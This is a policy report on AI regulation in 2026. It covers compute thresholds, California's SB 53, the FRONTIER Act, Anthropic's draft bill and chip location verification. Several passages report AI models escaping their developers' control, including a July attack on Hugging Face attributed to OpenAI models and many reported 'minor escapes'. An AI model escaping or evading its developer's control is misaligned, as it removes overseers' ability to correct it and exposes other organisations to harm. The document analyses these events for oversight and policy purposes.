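Researchers were already arguing about these problems two years earlier. Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter before closer tests. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the non-profit lab of the AI company Cohere, disagreed in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so the thresholds governments were writing would probably fail to reduce risk.

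One of her examples compared Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023, with Llama 3 8B, a much smaller one that Meta released seven months later, in 2024. Llama outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute. From their published sizes and training data, the 6ND formula gives about 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon was unusually inefficient for its size, so this pair probably overstates the general trend.

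The evidence from 2026 favours Hooker on fixed thresholds. A threshold used as a filter can flag some harmless models, because later tests will clear them, but it is of little use if it misses many of the models it is meant to find. If some of the most capable models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold missed some of the models that most needed testing. The evidence that they did depends heavily on one company's unaudited statement, but it is also what one would expect from the efficiency estimates.

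Heim and Koessler's position is stronger when applied to companies than to models. Anyone who can afford a run of 10^26 operations can probably also build a dangerous model with fewer, so the threshold still picks out the right developers even though it now misses some of the right models. They also never proposed that officials ignore everything below the threshold. The European Commission can designate a smaller model individually, but in California only the legislature can change which models the law covers. The Department of Technology's first annual recommendations to the legislature are due by 1 January 2027.

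### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

Lowering the threshold is the simplest change. If efficiency triples each year, a cut from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would make up for about two years of progress, and legislators would then have to cut it again. The lower threshold would also cover many more developers, since Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run of 10^25 operations costs only about $7 million. Most of these developers would face light duties under SB 53, because the heavier duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, but they would gain a reason to lobby against the change.

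A threshold could instead be relative, as Hooker suggested, covering the recently released models that rank highest by compute. This keeps the number of covered developers steady, but it makes the efficiency problem worse. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest known training run, and that run takes 10^27 operations today. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the threshold rises from 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 in two years. Over the same period, the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today falls to 1.1 × 10^25, about 144 times below the new threshold. A relative threshold suits a legislator who worries about whichever models are the most advanced, but it is much less suited to a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, because a model doesn't become safer when a rival trains a larger one. Officials would also have to know the size of the largest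 run, which companies rarely publish.

Legislators could also measure capability more directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Loss is usually defined as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1. In response to the proposal, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

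A limit based on loss would not go out of date the way a compute threshold does, because loss falls when algorithms improve. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that loss has drawbacks. It measures a model before reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Governments would also need a common set of test texts that no developer had trained on. Tests of specific skills such as hacking avoid the first problem, but a developer has to build most of the model before it can run them. With a compute threshold, a developer at least knows before training whether the law will apply.

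The remaining option is to regulate the company. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) and suggested that a developer's spending on AI research could determine whether the law covers it. Such a law would apply to all of a large developer's general-purpose models, including distilled ones and those that take little compute to train. It could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. It would also need to limit which models count, so that developers don't have to write safety reports on models such as spam filters.

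California already has most of what it needs for a company-level incident reporting rule. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The legislature could keep that threshold and extend the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. This approach works better for incidents than for safety plans. A safety plan has to exist before anyone knows which model will be dangerous, so lawmakers need some way to predict which models to cover. Because incidents are reported after they happen, the law can base the duty to report on how serious they were.

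### What the two reviews of November 2026 recommend

Thirteen researchers, led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment think tank and including Ziosi (2026), reviewed SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* about a year after it passed. They treat the law as a way to gather evidence, with developers designing and disclosing their own safety practices and the government checking their claims. They count the decision about which companies to cover among the early choices that will affect California's management of AI risk for years. The researchers also recommend that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and they examine how officials should sort the reports.

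A broader definition could make that sorting a lot of work. If each of the five companies that SB 53 covered in 2025 had as many losses of control as OpenAI reportedly admitted, the Office of Emergency Services would have to read 400 reports, many of them about minor escapes that did no damage. A definition that covers only escapes from the developer's own systems, or those that affect another organisation, would reduce the number of reports and still cover the July attack.

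Several contributors to the Carnegie review have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

Governor Newsom had also commissioned a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which his administration published on 18 November. Its recommendations go much further than SB 53. According to the governor's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow and could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. Independent testers would check models during training, development and use. Taken literally, "all AI companies" would mean that the baseline standards no longer depended on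 a compute threshold, but this is the wording of a press release, and a bill could easily be narrower.

The report recommends extending the disclosure rules to loss-of-control events such as the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). It also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The shorter deadline alone would have made no difference in July, because the law did not count that month's event as a critical safety incident.

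The same report proposes extending whistleblower protections to contractors, whom Wiener had removed from SB 53, and making independent audits compulsory. California had earlier dropped or weakened both proposals. The state would license the auditors and might assign them to developers. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had told state senators that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they test. Newsom had already signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which cover certifying and registering auditors, and ordered state agencies to speed up their work on both.

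By early December, four legislators had drafted bills based on the report, and Newsom planned an executive order to let agencies prepare for them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The order could not change SB 53's definition of an incident, because only the legislature can amend the law. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with legislators on "full incident reporting" and may call a special session so that new laws can take effect immediately.

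### Which limit kept the attack out of the law

OpenAI did not have to report the attack because the law generally counts a loss of control only if it causes an injury. This limit was political, because Wiener had narrowed the definition of an incident in 2025 as a concession to the bill's opponents. Reporting the attack required no new technology, since OpenAI was able to describe it publicly within the month. A law covering any serious loss of control of a frontier model would have required OpenAI to report the attack if at least one of the two models was trained with more than 10^26 operations. If neither was, the legislature would also have needed to change the definition of the models the law covers.

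Measuring training compute more accurately would not have helped in either case. Exact measurements might have shown that OpenAI's models were below the threshold, but that would only have given the company a second reason not to report.

Some capable models now fall outside the law for a more technical reason. Compute has become a worse proxy for capability, and no one has a reliable replacement. The legislature can avoid this problem for incident reporting by covering all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. If a new bill adds loss-of-control events but keeps the words "frontier model", the next attack like July's would be reportable only if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train.

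## Bills in the US Congress: where to set the line and whether states may go further

Congress can override any of these state laws by passing a federal one, a power lawyers call preemption. It can bar states from regulating a subject at all, or set a national minimum and leave stricter state laws in force ("floor preemption"). From July 2025 to December 2026, members of Congress fought harder over this choice than over which developers to cover.

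### Attempts to stop the states

In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led an attempt to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

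President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to some of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The order did not deter New York, where Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, or Illinois, which passed its law the following summer.

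In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens". It also opposed creating a new federal body to write rules for AI in general (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

### The bargain of June 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed private assessors to audit them every six months. A Commerce Department centre would license the assessors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In exchange, the draft would preempt state regulation of AI model development for three years, though states could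 still regulate how people use the models.

Safety groups mostly objected to the draft's preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling, and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the preemption. The Democrats who chair their party's House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Two software trade groups supported the draft.

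The sponsors then split the package, which might otherwise have needed approval from as many as eight committees. The House Science Committee approved its part in July. The safety rules became a separate bill, H.R. 9925, and went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. It keeps the states' threshold of 10^26 operations and, as California does, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. The bill divides developers into three tiers based on their revenue and spending over the previous three years.

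| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 | Publish a report with each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue over $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly compliance auditor; register |
| Very large | Also has revenue over $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months |

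The FRONTIER Act's spending test partly fixes a problem in the state laws, which exempt heavily funded companies with few sales from their main duties. Revenue of $50 million over three years is enough if the company also spends $1 billion. But a laboratory that spends $3 billion before it sells anything would still be in the lowest tier.

The Act's definition of an incident is much broader than California's. It includes any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face if at least one of the models involved took more than 10^26 operations to train. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

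The Act also lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute threshold, but not lower it, after considering "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper chips bring smaller companies over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it, but better algorithms let dangerous models stay below it, which is a reason to lower it. The Act doesn't allow the second change, even though Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were already below 10^26.

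### Assessors and emergency orders

As in Illinois, the yearly auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework. The licensed assessor must judge whether the framework is good enough, which the Act defines as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. The Act sets the same minimum harm for a catastrophic risk as California's law.

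Nobody can yet do this calculation reliably. Suppose a model might cause a cyberattack that does $10 billion in damage. The expected loss is $1 million if the probability is one in 10,000 and $100 million if it is one in 100. Two competent assessors could easily differ by that much, because they have no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the probability.

The Act's timetable allows for this difficulty. Very large developers do not need an assessor until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on work. If no applicant is good enough, the duty never begins. The timetable also creates a political risk, because an Under Secretary who disliked the duty could delay it by rejecting applicants.

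The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with each renewal requiring a new finding by the Secretary. Violations could cost $10 million a day. An order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, unless its terms exempted them. This would make distillation less useful as a way around a suspension.

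### Preemption beyond the federal duties

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law Section 9 targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate companies that use AI. California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI would probably be unaffected, because it relies on laws that don't single out AI developers.

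Unlike the June draft, the July text has no end date for preemption. It also preempts state law for far more companies than it regulates. The federal duties apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, but Section 9 protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations escaped its developer's control, the developer would not have to tell the federal government, and California could not pass an AI law requiring the developer to tell the state.

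The industry's main argument for preemption is the cost of complying with many different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the trade group's own assumptions.

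The argument is weak for frontier developers in particular. Most state AI bills don't address training compute, and the three laws that use the 10^26 threshold are nearly identical. A company that reported every incident within New York's 72 hours would usually meet California's 15-day deadline too. The argument would be stronger if states required different audits or safety standards, as California may in 2027.

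### A voluntary accord

While the bill waited in committee, Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but no court can enforce it.

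An agreement among six named companies doesn't need a compute threshold to establish whom it covers, but it doesn't cover a seventh company that catches up with them. A signatory that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment, whereas a very large developer that refused to hire an assessor under the FRONTIER Act could be fined $1 million a day.

The accord suggests that these companies think outside audits are possible. Some may still object to a law requiring them, but they would struggle to argue that such audits are impossible.

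### Anthropic's draft and the line at 10^25

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress. It sets the compute threshold at 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's and a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it listed the 10^26 threshold among the points to build on.

The company's spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) report that the framework covers a developer of models above 10^25 only if its yearly AI revenue is over $500 million or its yearly research spending is over $1 billion. Both attribute these conditions to the framework rather than the draft, so it is less certain that the draft repeats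 them exactly.

David Sacks, an investor who has served as Trump's adviser on AI, objected to the draft in a post the next day. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, but warned that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post.

He is right about the compute line taken alone. Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run of 10^25 operations cost $7 million in 2024. If the price of an operation fell by 30% a year, the same run would cost about $1.2 million after five years, which many start-ups could afford.

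Because of the size conditions, the framework would not cover a start-up that spends $7 million on training unless it spent more than 140 times that amount on research or earned $500 million a year from AI. The table applies the conditions of the framework and the FRONTIER Act to four hypothetical companies, each with constant annual revenue and spending over three years.

| Company | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
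|---|---|---|
| Start-up: model of 2 × 10^25; $20 million in AI revenue and $100 million in research a year | Not covered | Not covered |
| Software company: model of 3 × 10^25; $700 million in AI revenue and $300 million in research a year | Covered | Not covered |
| Laboratory with no sales: model of 5 × 10^26; $1.5 billion in research a year | Covered | Lowest tier |
| Leading developer: model of 5 × 10^26; $10 billion in AI revenue and $15 billion in research a year | Covered | Very large |

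Sacks has a point with the word "eventually" in the case of the software company. If a firm's AI revenue starts at $50 million and doubles every year, it passes $500 million in a little over three years. By then, training a model with 10^25 operations may be routine, which would leave revenue as the only real limit on which companies the law covers. The law could then cover successful companies that are far from the frontier. These would still be a small share of Silicon Valley's companies, because most will never earn $500 million a year from AI.

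Congress could fix this by letting an agency raise the dollar amounts, as the FRONTIER Act does. But Sacks's objection is much stronger if the draft lacks the framework's size conditions.

### The objection that the draft is too weak

Safety advocates attacked the same draft for doing too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the draft requires outside evaluators but doesn't license them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expects unlicensed evaluators to compete for developers' business by offering cheaper and less demanding reviews. The draft also gives the Commerce Department almost no power to write rules, so only Congress could update its standards.

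The critics' other main complaint is about how Anthropic's draft handles dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model first and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge. The judge would not have to defer to the department, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that passing it would leave the public less protected than under existing law.

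The judge could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not block a model likely to kill only a few people.

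The draft is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in a few places. Hashim says it has better provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" overall and said it would give evaluators better access to information than the House bill would, according to Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Bullock also offered a more sympathetic explanation for the weak shutdown power. A president who disliked a company could abuse a stronger power. Anthropic has reason to worry about this: the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk of abuse is a good reason to let a court review an order quickly, but a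 much weaker reason to tell the court to weigh only one side's harms or to leave evaluators unlicensed.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, accepted part of the criticism. He called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He defended the role of the courts but agreed that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use the power. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the reply and finds it inadequate, and argues that the government must be able to stop a model before the legal argument begins.

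Cimino also said the draft overrides state laws partly because some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing a bill that doesn't constrain regulation. Conceding preemption to these members made sense only while the bill needed their votes.

### The elections and Trahan's rewrite

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that from January they will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

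Sixteen days later, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws stand. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors with little human involvement. She had not released the full text by 29 November. Obernolte had not endorsed the changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him.

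Trahan could probably find a majority in the new House without Republican votes. Passing the bill into law would be harder:

- To get past a filibuster in the Senate, the Democrats would need four Republican votes.
- Trump could veto the bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, or 31 more votes than the Democrats' 259 in the House and 11 more than their 56 in the Senate, if every member voted.

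Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces". In March, his administration asked Congress for nearly the opposite of floor preemption, which lets states set stricter rules than the federal minimum. Trump has not said publicly what he would do with Trahan's version.

Some Republicans are interested in a law on catastrophic risk. John Thune, the Senate majority leader until January, and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. In the House, a new AI safety caucus has more than two dozen members, and one of its three chairs is a Republican. None of this commits anyone to vote for a bill that leaves state laws in place.

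The elections also made preemption more valuable to the industry and harder to get. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and full control of government in six more states. Those states could pass stricter laws well before Congress agrees on a bill.

### How well the political forecasts held up

In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). At the end of November, the co-sponsors were divided and the new text was unpublished, so a December vote looked very unlikely. The bill as introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January.

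Zvi's forecast was more accurate. In October he argued against accepting a compromise on preemption because he expected the House, and probably the Senate, to change hands soon. Both did, and within weeks Trahan had dropped the version of preemption she had accepted in June. A campaigner who treated the June bargain as the best available would have given up the state laws because of a political constraint that lasted five months.

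The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 showed that it would not stop states from acting without offering federal rules in return. The vote was poor evidence of how the Senate would treat a bargain that included federal rules, the kind Cruz and others were drafting a year later.

Opinion polls showed support for more AI regulation but were not precise enough to predict a vote. Hendrix reports that in an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Someone with that view could favour either Trahan's summer bill or her autumn one. The result also doesn't measure how much people care about the issue, and many Republicans in Congress supported preemption despite it.

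The NBC exit poll is better evidence that people cared. More than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But as Lau and colleagues describe it, the result combines the two subjects, and a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion on training thresholds. Without the exact wording of the question, it is hard to know how many voters had AI safety in mind.

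### Whether anyone could carry out the disputed provisions

Developers can count operations against a line at 10^25 as easily as one at 10^26. The dispute between Sacks and Anthropic is about which companies should have duties. The dollar conditions raise a small accounting problem, because a company such as Google would have to decide how much of its search revenue counts as "from AI". Congress could avoid this by using total revenue, as the FRONTIER Act does, although that Act still requires companies to separate their spending on AI.

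Licensing evaluators is administratively possible, since governments already license auditors in other fields. Preempting state laws requires no technology. Whether the Commerce Secretary or a judge should have the power to suspend a model is a question of whom to trust. Both would face the same technical problem, because it is hard to show that a catastrophe is imminent.

The FRONTIER Act's requirement that assessors weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk would be the hardest provision to carry out. It has drawn much less opposition than preemption, and safety advocates mostly want assessors to have more power.

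Preemption is therefore the most likely reason that the co-sponsors no longer agree, but it may not be why Congress passed nothing in 2026. By mid-September, none of the 11 less disputed bills that the Science Committee approved in July had reached the House floor either. Congress then stayed out of session until after the elections, so even an undisputed FRONTIER Act might not have passed in time.

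## Requiring AI chips to report where they are

Congress has come closer to passing a law on AI chips than one on AI models. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to add three chip export bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a way to verify their location.

The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. Sellers need a licence from the Commerce Department, which can refuse it. Ansari considers export controls the most fully implemented way of enforcing limits on AI hardware. These controls restrict what a developer can buy, whereas the compute thresholds in American and European law mostly determine what it must disclose. But officials can't tell from the controls alone where a chip goes after the sale.

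Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual smuggling route. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000, and nobody knows the total. A Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China this way in three months. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the non-profit C4ADS traced only $13.4 million worth through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025.

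### What the Chip Security Act requires

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every chip already subject to the export controls, and on computers containing one. The verification mechanism would have to be in place before anyone exported or re-exported the chip, or transferred it within a foreign country. It could be software, firmware (the low-level code that runs a device), hardware or a physical safeguard.

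The duty to report would fall on companies with an export licence or other authorisation. They would have to tell the Commerce Department promptly if they had credible information that a chip:

- was somewhere other than the location in the licence application
- had gone to a different user
- had been the target of tampering, including attempts to fake its location.

The department could also check locations itself and keep a record of each exported chip and its current user. The bill did not specify how often anyone had to check. It gave the department a year to study stronger mechanisms, such as verifying what work a chip is doing or changing how a smuggled chip functions. The department would then have up to two more years to require any it chose.

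The sponsors soon softened the text. That July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to a year. It also required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism instead of "outfitted with" one, which leaves more room for safeguards outside the chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gives the vote as 42 to 0.

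By November, companies could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Inspections and sworn statements need no new technology, but signals are the hardest to evade.

### How a delay limits the distance

The signal method relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light. It has four steps:

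1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number that it has never used before. The server signs the message so that the chip can recognise the sender, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against its record for that chip.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

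Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second. Because the signal has to go there and back, the server halves the total:

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × delay ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds by cable, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, since signing the number takes time and cables rarely run in a straight line. These delays can only make the estimated distance too large. Radio signals travel through air at about 300,000 km a second, so a cautious official would use a limit of 1,500 km in case someone had built a radio link.

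Suppose a company is licensed to keep chips in southern Malaysia, and the landmark server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chips aren't there, even if the signal travels at the speed of radio. The test is harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a chip across the border on a fibre connection. Getting a reply that fast would probably require a server in the same city as the chips.

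With several servers, officials can narrow the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining a network of several dozen servers for several years would cost less than $1 million, which is tiny compared with the price of the chips.

### What the method cannot show

A fast reply shows that a chip is nearby, but a slow one does not show that it is far away, because a busy network can delay a reply even from the next building. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be switched off, broken, in a warehouse or in a Chinese data centre with no outside connection. Officials would have to ask its owner or send an inspector to find out which.

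Even a low rate of missed replies would create a lot of work. If a million exported chips were due for a check and 1% failed to reply for innocent reasons, officials would have 10,000 to follow up. Transformer describes the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, as extremely short of resources. Checks could still help the Bureau decide where to send its few inspectors.

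The method also can't show who is using a chip or what they are doing with it. A chip in Malaysia gives the same reply whether a local university or a company in Beijing is renting it.

The chip needs a unique secret key that its owner can't copy, and firmware that can sign a reply quickly. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer from the approved location while the real chip was elsewhere. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could hold the key and sign replies, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s.

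Those protections may stop a reseller but not a government laboratory. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains that chip makers usually design commercial security for weaker attackers and cut back on testing to release products quickly. A smuggler's customer would own the chip and could spend months trying to open it. Ansari argues that tampering doesn't have to be impossible, as long as it leaves evidence. That standard is easier to meet, but someone still has to examine the chip, which is difficult once it is in China.

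### What exists and what needs new chips

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026. The table gives his ratings for those most relevant to export controls. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Deployable now | Inspectors and legal access |
| Analysing customs data for smuggling routes | Deployable now | Trade records |
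| Keeping a registry of chips | Near-term | A unique identity for each chip and an authority to keep records |
| Checking location by delay, in software | Near-term | New firmware or software and landmark servers |
| Checking location with strong protection against tampering | Needs research and development | New chips |
| Counting a chip's operations securely | Needs research and development | New chips |
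| Disabling a chip when its licence expires | Needs research and development | New chips for strong security |
| Limiting connections between chips | Speculative | New chips |

Chips such as the H100 already count their own operations, using counters that engineers added to find faults, not to detect cheating. Ansari considers these counters weak evidence because owners can access them through the firmware.

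A secure version would take up little space on the chip. One design for an off-switch spreads 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Designing and testing a secure chip, then waiting for it to replace older ones, would be harder. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take five and a half to eight years in total. If companies started in January 2027, secure chips would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

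The Chip Security Act could take effect sooner, because Congress could start with inspections and software checks. However, the location requirement applies only when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover chips already smuggled into China.

### The worldwide rule and the H200 sales

The Biden administration had tried a much broader rule before Huizenga introduced his bill. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that it required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions for eighteen allies. Many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, while applications for the most sensitive destinations would normally fail.

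The caps relied on adding up the processing power of exported chips, which sellers already know. Location checks would have made the rule harder to evade, but the new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, before finding out whether evasion was a problem. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration relaxed the controls on China itself, agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

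Tencent's share alone would have been enough for frontier training. If all 150,000 chips were H200s, which have about the same peak speed as H100s, and ran at 40% of that speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 20 days. Location reporting makes no difference when the government has approved a chip's sale to China.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. American officials began investigating in 2024 whether it had diverted chips to China. In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

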